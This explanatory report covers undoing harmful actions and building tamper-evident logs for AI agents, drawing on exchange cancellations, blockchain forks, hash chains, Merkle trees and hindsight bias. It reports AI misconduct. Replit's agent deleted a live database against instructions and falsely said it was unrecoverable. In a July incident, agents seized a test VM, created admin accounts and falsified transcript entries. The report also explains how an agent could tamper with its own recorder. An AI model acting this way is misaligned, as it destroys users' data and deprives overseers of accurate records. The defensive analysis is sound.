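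The High Court rejected their case on all grounds in November 2023. Elliott lost again in the Court of Appeal in October 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025. The Court of Appeal accepted that Elliott's trades counted as property. But as Linklaters explains, Elliott had made them under rules that allowed the LME to cancel them, so its rights had always been subject to that power.

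Two months after the litigation ended, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, fined the LME £9.2 million, reduced from £13.2 million because the exchange settled early. The FCA found that the LME's failures had let the price rise much faster than would otherwise have been possible (FOW, 2025). The cancellation was lawful, but better control during the night might have made it unnecessary, or at least left fewer trades to cancel.

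### Rewriting a blockchain

No exchange officer can cancel a payment on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy and extend one block of transactions at a time. Reversing a payment requires a fork, in which enough of the people running those computers adopt software that follows a different version of the ledger.

In August 2010, Bitcoin's users reversed a transaction that had exploited a software fault to create more than 184 billion bitcoins, in a currency meant to have at most 21 million. The total was too large for the software to store, so the software misread it as a small number and accepted the transaction. Within hours, developers released a corrected version that rejected the block containing the transaction. Users who installed it built a new chain from the previous block, and after about 50 blocks the new chain overtook the faulty one. Bitcoin was then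 a small project with an active founder, and hardly anyone could argue that the extra coins were legitimate.

Reversing a theft on Ethereum in 2016 was more controversial. The DAO was an investment fund run by computer code, and in June a thief used a flaw in the code to take about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million. The thief could move the ether only into another fund with the same code, which prevented withdrawals for several weeks. Ethereum's developers and users spent that time arguing and preparing new software. On 20 July most of them adopted a fork that moved the fund's ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Other payments made since the theft remained in place. A minority refused the change and kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the stolen coins.

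In May 2025, thieves took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. They moved about $60 million to Ethereum, but Sui's validators, the operators who approve transactions, refused to process transfers of the other $160 million or so. A week later, a vote weighted by holdings of Sui's currency approved a software change to move the frozen money without the thieves' signature. The change could recover only the money still on Sui, so Cetus used its own reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation to compensate users for most of the rest.

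Nobody reversed the largest theft. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole almost $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. They had tampered with the web page that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff authorised the theft without realising it. This time no code stopped the thieves from moving the ether, and they quickly spread it across many accounts and exchanged much of it for other currencies. Restoring an earlier version of the ledger would have undone the theft, but also everyone else's transactions since then. Bybit covered the loss with borrowed ether and its own funds, so customers lost nothing.

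The public ledger let investigators follow much of the money for weeks. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that about 69 per cent of the money was still traceable but less than 4 per cent had been frozen. An investigator may know which account holds stolen money and still be unable to freeze or recover it.

### Who should have the power to reverse?

Anyone who can return stolen money can also take money from its rightful owners. Sui's validators froze thieves' funds, but they could freeze a political opponent's funds by the same method. The people who stayed with Ethereum Classic objected to rewriting the ledger partly for this reason. They had joined a system in which nobody was supposed to be able to do that, and they feared that if a majority did it once for a popular cause, it would face pressure to do it again.

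The nickel case shows why a legitimate authority may not be neutral either. The LME was deciding how to handle a crisis its own staff had made worse, and it was largely immune from damages if it decided badly. Jane Street said it had sued because traders should be confident that exchanges will respect trades made in good faith (Tobin and Desai, 2023, *London Metal Exchange Triumphs in Lawsuit Over Canceled Nickel Trades*). Traders who doubt this may trade less, or demand a better price for the risk, even if the exchange never abuses its power.

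Fixed thresholds and short deadlines limit this problem by leaving less to decide after everyone knows who would gain. But they make it harder to correct a mistake that the rules did not foresee, as with the US Bancorp trades. An independent appeal can help with both problems if it is decided before the assets are transferred to others.

Attackers also target the systems used to undo harm. Someone who steals the password for restoring a company's backups may be able to delete the backups, as ransomware attackers have done, or restore an old version with a known flaw. An AI agent should therefore not normally hold the credentials for the system meant to undo its work.

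### Undo for AI agents

The simplest way to undo an agent's work is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the whole system at one moment. This also removes any useful work people have done since. If an agent corrupts a customer database on Monday and the firm notices on Thursday, restoring Monday's copy loses three days of orders. A complete action log can help, because staff can restore the copy and then reapply the good changes from the log. They still have to check whether any of those changes relied on the corrupted data.

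In a staged commit, the agent works on a separate copy, and its changes take effect only after a check. Databases do something similar with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. Delays are another option. If Harlow Joinery held every payment to a new account for three days, it could cancel one in that time by deleting it from the queue. But Harlow took fourteen days to discover the fraud, so the delay would not have helped unless someone had used the three days to telephone the supplier.

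Sometimes the only remedy is a second action that offsets the first, such as issuing a refund or cancelling a booking. Some effect of the first action may remain, for example if the hotel keeps a deposit.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined several of these methods in *GoEX*, an early design for software that runs agents' actions. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge code before it runs, so agents could often act first if users had a reliable way to undo the action. When an action couldn't be undone, GoEX would limit the possible damage by restricting what the agent could access. The argument depends on correctly identifying which actions can be undone. Deleting a chat message, for instance, undoes sending it only if nobody has read it.

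Later systems have had some success in tests. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a group of agents that repair faults in cloud software. If a repair makes the software worse, they undo it and try something else. On two sets of test problems, STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents. The comparison is between whole agent systems, so undoing may account for only part of the gain. Still, the result suggests that undo can make an agent more capable as well as safer, because the agent can try repairs that may not work.

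Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, tested software that saves the state of the files before a coding agent acts and restores it if the action fails. It rolled back every failed action in the test and added about 1.8 seconds to each. That is a small delay for a step that might destroy a project, but restoring files is the easy case. If a command also emails one of the files to a customer, the rollback does not remove the email from the customer's inbox.

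A long run of actions can be reliably undone only if each action is very likely to be reversible. If an agent takes 50 actions and each can be undone 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of undoing all of them is only about 61 per cent (0.99 to the power of 50). A snapshot of the whole system avoids this problem for everything it covers, because restoring it doesn't require reversing the actions one by one.

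### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to build. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

When Lemkin asked, the agent admitted what it had done but told him that the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. All four requirements for reversal were met: a copy existed, Lemkin had the right to restore it, the data was still on systems that Replit controlled, and he noticed soon enough. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding the database by hand, or let the copy expire.

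An agent's statement about whether its action can be undone is therefore weak evidence. The agent can also make the more dangerous mistake of believing an action can be undone when it can't. If it wrongly believes a backup exists, it may delete something it would otherwise have left alone. The only good way to know that a backup works is to restore from it occasionally, before anyone needs it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from live ones and promised easier restoration and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases is the most important change, because an agent working on the development copy can then ignore an instruction without destroying live data.

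### What stays final

Lemkin could recover his database because the agent had deleted the records, not published them. Disclosure is harder to undo, though the damage can sometimes be limited. A company can make a stolen password useless by replacing it, as Hugging Face did with two of its credentials after the July break-in. But this doesn't undo what the thief read in the meantime, and a source whose name an agent reveals to a violent government can't become anonymous again.

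The theft of model weights also can't be undone. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has all of them can run the model without its developer or retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can delete its own copy but not the thief's. A court can order the thief, if found, to delete the weights, but it can't easily establish that no other copy exists. The developer can still use the log to find out which model was taken and who needs a warning.

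Courts award money after a wrongful death, but it goes to the survivors. If an agent changes the dose on a hospital prescription and the patient dies, investigators may be able to use the log to establish who was responsible and prevent the next death. A pharmacist who had to approve the change before it took effect could have saved the first patient as well.

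## Who controls the record, and how can tampering be made visible?

If the hospital's agent could edit its own log, investigators might blame the wrong person for the fatal dose. An employee could also alter the log to hide a mistake. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since the early 1990s. Their methods make a log tamper-evident, meaning that a later reader can detect changes, but they don't stop anyone from making them.

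### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If Harlow Joinery's accountant notes the hash of Monday's log, she can hash the file again on Friday and compare the two hashes. She doesn't need to trust whoever kept the file, as long as she kept the first hash herself.

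A log grows all day, so the recorder links each new entry to the ones before it. In a hash chain, it computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash together:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means "joined to". The example hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay £500 for timber | 0000 | 3f9a |
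| 2 | Pay £18,400, invoice 2207 | 3f9a | c71e |
| 3 | Pay £75 for screws | c71e | 08bd |

If someone changes £18,400 to £1,840 in entry 2, the entry's hash will no longer match the original hash, c71e, stored in entry 3. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for sealing the records of AI agents, traces this kind of linking to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

A forger who controls the whole file can recompute every later hash and leave no inconsistency. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that takes about 48 microseconds to record an agent's action. At that speed, a forger could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under a minute. If the accountant has kept the latest hash, 08bd, somewhere the forger can't reach, she can detect a change to any entry up to that point.

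### Keys that change after every entry

A machine may run for weeks before anyone outside can collect a hash of its log. Bellare and Yee (1997) and Schneier and Kelsey (1999) worked out how to protect the entries written before an intruder takes over the machine.

The machine starts with a secret key, K₁, and a trusted outsider keeps a copy. For each entry the machine computes a tag, a kind of hash that only someone with the key can produce. It then replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one:

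tagᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, eᵢ), then Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ)

MAC stands for message authentication code, the function that produces the tag. An intruder who takes over after entry 1,000 finds only K₁₀₀₁. He can forge entries from then on, but to forge entry 1,000 he would have to run the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. Cryptographers call this protection forward integrity. The outsider can start from K₁, compute each later key and check every tag.

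The intruder can still delete entries. If he removes the last ten and continues with K₁₀₀₁, the outsider will notice that ten keys have gone unused. But if he removes them and writes nothing more, the log appears to end at entry 990. To detect that, the outsider needs to know how long the log should be, for example because the machine normally reports its latest entry number every hour.

Key management matters too. An old backup containing K₁ or a dishonest outsider would let an intruder forge everything. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) notes the further drawback that a checker has to work through such a log in sequence.

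If a fraudster hijacks Harlow's payments agent at 10:42, forward integrity protects the entries from earlier that morning. It does little against an agent that controls its own recorder and intends to deceive from its first entry, because there are no earlier honest entries to protect.

### Proving one entry among a million

An auditor who wants to check one payment shouldn't have to read all the others, many of which may be confidential. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, lets her check one entry against a single hash for the whole log. For four entries, A, B, C and D, the recorder hashes each entry and then combines the hashes in pairs:

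h_AB = H(h_A ‖ h_B)

h_CD = H(h_C ‖ h_D)

root = H(h_AB ‖ h_CD)

Suppose the auditor already has the root and wants to check C. The company gives her C and two hashes, h_D and h_AB. She hashes C, combines the result with h_D to get h_CD, and combines that with h_AB. If the result matches her root, C was in the log in exactly that form. The two hashes don't let her read the other three entries.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. With a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, that comes to about 640 bytes.

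*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses such trees to check an untrusted log keeper. The keeper must be able to prove that an entry is still present and that today's log extends yesterday's. The four-entry tree also illustrates the second proof, called a consistency proof. If yesterday's log held only A and B, its root was h_AB. The keeper supplies h_CD, and the auditor combines it with yesterday's root. If the result matches today's root, A and B are still in the log, unchanged.

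The method is fast enough for large logs. In their presentation, Crosby and Wallach reported handling more than 1,750 entries and 8,000 audits a second. But an auditor has to ask for the proofs and save the old roots, or whoever keeps the log can rewrite it without anyone noticing.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known use of these methods protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Google had no list it could check for certificates issued in its name.

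Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google developed, provides a public list of issued certificates. Authorities submit certificates to logs built as Merkle trees. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add the certificate, traditionally within a day. Site owners and security companies run monitors that read the new entries and look for certificates nobody requested. The monitors also request consistency proofs, so an operator can't remove an entry undetected.

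An authority could still leave a false certificate out of the logs. But major browsers reject certificates that come without the log operators' promises to record them, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to a thief. Harlow could similarly have its bank refuse any transfer from the payments agent that lacked a receipt from an outside log. The agent then couldn't make a payment through that bank without logging it.

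Certificate Transparency mostly detects false certificates after the fact. A false certificate with valid promises works until a monitor finds it and browsers stop accepting it.

A dishonest operator can also show different people different logs. Consistency proofs rule this out only within what one reader has seen, although *Right to History* (2026), which proposes similar logs for AI agents, describes them as guaranteeing that the log has not split. An operator could show a victim's browser a log that contains a false certificate and show Google's monitor a log without it. Both logs could grow consistently for years, and each reader's proofs would be valid.

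The two readers can detect the deception by comparing roots. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, prove that it cheated. Browsers also require promises from more than one log, so several operators would usually have to collude. A company's agent log may have only one outside reader, such as an auditor, who has nobody to compare roots with unless the company is required to publish them.

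### False entries and missing ones

None of these methods would have exposed Wirecard's forged bank confirmations, because they detect only later changes.

Omissions are just as hard to detect from inside the log. Zhao reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which an agent's software kept a hash-chained log of its own activity. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. Checking the chain revealed none of them, because the software hashed whatever it wrote, true or false. A log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

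Even a good outside record may leave the auditor unsure what happened. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server delivered four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. To tell which, the auditor needs another record, such as one that identifies the program that sent each email.

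This makes it easier to prove misconduct than to prove its absence. An auditor can refute the claim that a person approved every email the agent sent with one genuine email and a complete list of permissions that doesn't cover it. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email, including any the agent didn't log.

### Logs that have gone

An honest log is also useless if it is gone before anyone reads it. Many systems give logs a fixed amount of space and overwrite the oldest entries when it fills up. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak, who works on incident response at the security company LevelBlue, says evidence starts to disappear as soon as an incident happens. Firewall records of what a company's computers sent to AI services are often gone by the time her team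 arrives.

Wityak says companies have repeatedly promised her team logs, then reported three days later that they couldn't find them or had never kept them. Her company sells incident response services, and she gives no figures, but her account fits Mandiant's finding that companies commonly delete logs long before they discover a patient intruder. A sensible precaution is to suspend all log deletion at the first serious alert, before anyone knows which entries matter. A company can also test itself by checking whether anyone can produce a specific entry from two months ago.

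Hashes don't protect a log against loss. If a company keeps the root hash but loses the entries, the hash proves that a log existed, but nobody can reconstruct the log from it. Investigators can sometimes recover a little from what the agents produced. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an investigator can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a document. It attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly in ordinary tests, but only 22 to 24 per cent when the researchers removed every label identifying the agents. The method has to be in place before the agents write anything, and it can't restore deleted log entries.

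A company may also have good reasons to delete entries, such as protecting its customers' privacy. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, encrypts the sensitive part of each entry and erases it after a set period. The hashes cover the decision and a digest of the sensitive part, so the chain remains valid after the erasure, which the system also logs. Investigators can still prove that a request took place and whether the system allowed it.

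What else they can establish depends on which fields survive. If Harlow erased the account number along with the email, it could prove that its agent had made an approved payment but not where the money went. Short entries take up little storage. At 512 bytes each, the size in Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype, entries for 10,000 payments a day would take up less than 2 gigabytes a year. Harlow could keep the time, amount, account and permission for several years, and delete the emails and the agent's reasoning much sooner.

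### What tamper-evident agent logs cost

Recording takes little computing time. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 47.6 microseconds per event for their full system, compared with 20.3 for a plain log. At the full system's median, recording 1,000 actions would take about a twentieth of a second. One event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder was closing a batch and signing its root, but it could do that in the background. Most of the events were synthetic. On 38 events from real coding agents, the full system added about 14 microseconds each.

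*AuditWeave* (2026) reports a much higher relative overhead, with hash-chained recording taking 93 times as long as a plain log. But the plain log was a list in memory, which takes almost no time to extend. The chained version still recorded about 44,600 events a second on one processor core, or 22 microseconds each.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also attacked their log at ten positions to test what each layer of protection adds. The last column of the table includes anchoring, which means depositing the roots somewhere outside the company's control.

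| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain did not detect changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The perfect scores show that the software does what the mathematics predicts, but not how it would perform against an attacker who could choose another target, such as the program that writes the entries.

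Their prototype leaves out the agent's written reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. This avoids some privacy and contract problems, but without the reasoning, investigators of the July incident would have lacked much of their best evidence about what the agents intended.

### Who holds the keys, the storage and the recorder?

On an ordinary server, someone other than the suspect usually keeps the log. But an AI agent that runs the server may control the log, the signing keys and the software that writes the entries. The table compares places to keep the record.

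| Where the record is | Protection it adds | Who can still falsify or lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own environment | Reveals changes by someone without the keys | The agent, or anyone who takes over its machine |
| Company systems the agent can't reach | Stops the agent from editing past entries | Company staff, or an agent that breaks into those systems |
| With the company, but an outsider holds the roots | Reveals later changes by the company too | Whoever writes the entries; the company can still lose or withhold them |
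| An outsider holds full copies | Entries survive if the company deletes its own | Whoever writes the entries; the outsider can lose or leak its copies |

The agent's own environment is the weakest place to keep the log. An agent with administrator access can usually change any log stored there, and can often switch off the program that writes it. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, agents gained full control of the virtual machine that contained their test environment. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

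A company can do better by having a separate system write the log and hold the keys. The agent sends its requests to this system, which records each one before passing it on. The agent should have no other route to the bank or the mail server, because the recorder can't log what it never receives. If the company lets agents maintain its software, it should require a person to approve any change to the recorder. Otherwise an agent could make a small update that looked routine but stopped the recorder from logging one type of action.

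The company itself may want to change the record after an expensive mistake. Depositing roots with an outsider makes such a change detectable without revealing the entries. The outsider could be an auditor, a time-stamping service or a public blockchain. Each requires some trust, for instance that a time-stamping service won't backdate a signature.

Bindschaedler and colleagues favour a blockchain when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a custodian beforehand. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap network built on Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the system logs one event a second and the company deposits each root on time, an intruder could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of the record undetected. They accept that write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that an agreed custodian may be cheaper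 and simpler. They compared the trust each option requires but did not test the alternatives.

Somebody also has to check the deposited roots, because the blockchain would not alert anyone if a company deposited them late or skipped a week when it had something to hide. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that operators could put up money that anyone who proves a fraud can claim, which would give outsiders a reason to check.

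Hardware could also sign a statement of exactly which program it is running, so that an outsider could check that the company is using the published recorder and not a modified one. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this for future work and warn that a stolen hardware key would defeat it.

The July incident shows why a claim about tampering should specify which record it refers to. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, all small in scale as far as they could tell. OpenAI's technical report says none of the tampering attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

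The METR figure covers only the transcripts OpenAI supplied, and the investigators could not rule out having missed more elaborate falsifications. OpenAI's statement covers only the tampering attempts the company noticed, and it was least likely to notice the successful ones. The statement also concerns the logs used for grading and monitoring, and OpenAI does not say whether these are the same as the transcripts it gave to METR.

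Both statements could be true if the records are different. If they are the same, the statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI meant something narrower, such as that no agent had altered existing log entries. The investigators guessed that a scorer would have read transcripts like theirs, which suggests one record, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to check it.

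If OpenAI had deposited a signed root hash and a count of its transcripts with an outside party every hour, the investigators could have checked that their copies were unaltered and how many others existed. To find out whether the entries were true, they would still have needed a second record that the agents couldn't reach, such as network traffic logged by a separate system.

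## Do investigators judge fairly when they already know the outcome?

Investigators usually know the outcome before they read a log, which can distort their judgement in two ways even if nobody has altered the log. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more foreseeable than it was, so an investigator reading Harlow Joinery's log thinks anyone could have seen the fraud coming. Outcome bias makes a decision look worse because it ended badly, even to someone who knows exactly how risky it was. An investigator might accept that the chance of fraud was 1 in 500 and still judge a clerk who took that risk more harshly if fraud followed.

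### Estimating a risk after the event

The best-known demonstration of hindsight bias is *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event with four possible endings, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group did not learn the ending. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different ending was true, so three of the four had false information. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

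Students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57 per cent. Across all the events, hearing that something had happened raised its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending, and the increase was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who didn't know the ending had answered, and those who knew it themselves guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. Investigators who know the outcome are in much the same position when they try to work out what staff should have expected.

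Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's database of replications lists one success and two failures. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference in their planned tests. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12.

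Larger collections of studies suggest a modest effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, or roughly 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault and colleagues, 2004) found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't know it would. Both analyses were done before researchers commonly registered studies in advance, so they may overstate the effect.

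### The same operation, with and without a death

Outcome bias seems to be larger. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 medical cases to judge. In one, a man of 55 had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor went ahead with the operation. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated this decision 0.85 on average when told the man lived and −0.05 when told he died. Across all the matched cases, they rated decisions 0.70 points higher on average when the outcome was good.

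The students knew the odds and had the same information as the doctor, so the death gave them no evidence about the quality of the decision. They saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which might have reduced the effect. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the bypass case to 692 people, each of whom read only one version. Ratings of the decision differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations between the success and failure versions. Even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

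Professionals judging realistic cases make similar errors. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which anaesthesia had harmed a patient. They wrote a second version of each case that kept the care identical but changed the injury from temporary to permanent, or the reverse. Making a temporary injury permanent lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and making a permanent one temporary raised it by 28. Both biases may have contributed, because nobody told the reviewers how likely the injury had been.

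A modest shift in estimated risk can reverse a verdict if the risk is close to the level that justifies a precaution. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who considered the evidence at an imaginary planning hearing, before any flood, thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. A majority of those who considered parallel evidence at an imaginary trial after a flood found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

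### One alert in 500

A complete log may not correct these errors, even though it preserves what people knew at the time. It also holds every warning that anyone received, and an investigator who works backwards from the harm will find the one that mattered. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." His students showed a similar effect when they judged how relevant each fact in the passage about the war was. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for students who had no ending and 4.1 for those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

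Suppose that Harlow's software raises an alert, "Supplier details do not match file", whenever an invoice differs from the firm's records. In three years it has raised 500 alerts. The first 499 were false alarms, and the last was for invoice 2207, which cost the firm £18,400. An investigator who searches the log for that invoice finds that the software raised an alert before the payment and the clerk dismissed it. She won't see the other 499 alerts unless she looks for them.

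What should the clerk have believed when the last alert arrived? A simple way to estimate a rare risk, known as Laplace's rule of succession, is to add one to the number of harmful cases and two to the total:

(0 + 1) / (499 + 2) = 1/501 ≈ 0.2 per cent.

After the fraud, the same rule gives

(1 + 1) / (500 + 2) = 2/502 ≈ 0.4 per cent.

The fraud is evidence about future alerts, and Harlow should now treat them as about twice as risky as before. Raising the estimate further would be biased, and so would blaming the clerk for not knowing what he could only have learned from the fraud.

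Knight Capital's 97 error emails look damning now that the outcome is known. To judge the staff who ignored them, an investigator would want to know how many such emails arrived on mornings when nothing went wrong. The investigator could count them in a complete log, but not in an extract that contains only the entries leading up to the harm.

### When "hindsight" is a poor excuse

A careless company can also say that everything looks obvious afterwards. To tell bad luck from negligence, an investigator can ask what staff knew, what similar alerts had led to, and what the downsides of acting would have been.

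The cost matters as much as the probability. At 1 in 501, the expected loss from ignoring one of Harlow's alerts is £18,400 ÷ 501, or about £37. The table compares this with the cost of three possible responses, assuming each would prevent the fraud. The last column is for an investigator who knows the fraud happened and thinks the risk must have been 20 per cent.

| Response to each alert | Cost | Worth it at 0.2% (expected loss £37)? | Worth it at 20% (expected loss £3,680)? |
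|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone the supplier | £5 | Yes | Yes |
| Hire a fraud investigator | £300 | No | Yes |
| Stop all payments for a day | £2,000 | No | Yes |

The biased investigator is wrong to blame the firm for not hiring a fraud investigator or stopping all payments, but she is right to blame it for not making the telephone call. Calling about all 500 alerts would have cost £2,500 and saved £18,400, so Harlow can't excuse itself by saying that the risk was only 0.2 per cent.

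A fair comparison of alerts uses features that staff could see at the time and had some reason to consider important. Suppose most of the 500 concerned misspelt names and old addresses, and only 20 concerned a new bank account, the last of which was the fraud. Anyone who opened the invoice could have seen the difference. The estimate becomes 1/21, or nearly 5 per cent, and the expected loss is £876, which would justify hiring the investigator as well. But if she narrows the group further, to new accounts on a Monday for more than £18,000, she may be left with only the fraud itself.

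OpenAI has said that the early signals of its July incident look clearer in hindsight, which is surely true. But by 27 June its responders already knew about the agents' message board, and pausing the hacking test would have lost only some research time. Those facts count against the decision to continue, whatever happened later. To judge that decision, an outsider would still need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

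Courts face the same difficulty. In 2009 an earthquake killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, six days after a group of experts had met to assess the risk. In 2012 a court sentenced members of the group to six years in prison for manslaughter. *Looking Backward and Forward* (2016), a research review, presents the verdict as a likely case of hindsight bias. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014. But the prosecution had also objected to reassuring statements made to residents. Those statements may have been careless whether or not an earthquake followed, and investigators can judge them against the evidence available that day.

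A bad outcome is sometimes fair evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey point out that investigators who don't know what the decision-maker knew can infer something about it from the outcome, and may have to if the decision-maker has reason to mislead them. A complete log removes much of this justification because it shows what information staff had. If a company has deleted its log or refuses to produce it, investigators have better grounds for treating the outcome as evidence against the company.

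### Which remedies work?

Telling people to ignore the outcome does little to reduce hindsight bias. In Fischhoff's experiments, it reduced the effect from 10.8 to 9.2 points, which was not a significant difference. Kamin and Rachlinski's attempt to counter the bias made no significant difference either.

Hiding the outcome has much better support. In a sense, most of these experiments test it, because the comparison group doesn't know the outcome. A company could give reviewers the log up to the moment of the decision and ask what they would have done. But reviewers will guess that something went wrong if they only see logs from incidents. The company would need to mix in similar cases that ended harmlessly, which takes more of the reviewers' time. Other investigators still need to know the outcome to establish what caused the harm and who needs compensation.

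If the outcome is already public, reviewers can try to reduce hindsight bias by considering how else things might have gone. In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes and colleagues (1988) asked neuropsychologists to judge a case after learning the diagnosis. Those who first gave a reason for each possible diagnosis were less likely to show the bias. The exercise should be short, because *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking people for ten ways an event could have turned out differently increased the bias. People struggled to think of ten and apparently concluded that the event had been hard to avoid.

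Companies can also set standards in advance, such as requiring staff to phone a supplier before paying a new account. An investigator can then check whether staff made the call, which depends much less on how foreseeable the fraud looks now. Less experimental evidence supports this remedy, and a company could protect itself by setting a low standard. Hindsight can also bias people's judgment of whether the rule itself was good enough, so they should test it against all 500 alerts.

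It would also help if the clerk recorded why he dismissed an alert and how risky he thought it was. In another of Fischhoff's studies, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. For events they believed had happened, they later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The clerk may misremember in the same way, and a note made at the time would guard against errors in both his memory and the investigator's.

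### AI judges that know the ending

AI models now do much of the first reading of agents' logs, so the models' biases matter too. The evidence on their hindsight bias is mixed. Almeida and colleagues found in 2024 that language models showed much larger hindsight effects than people when judging legal responsibility, according to *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026).

Newer models did better on a different task. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, told models which of two possible outcomes had occurred in each of 90 everyday situations and asked them to set it aside. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two settings) all rated the outcome slightly less likely, on average, than they had without knowing it. Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher when it was not asked to set the outcome aside. Perhaps the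 models overcorrected, but Jhang does not identify a cause, and the models may have seen the situations in training. Estimating how an everyday event will turn out is also much easier than judging staff who dismissed an alert.

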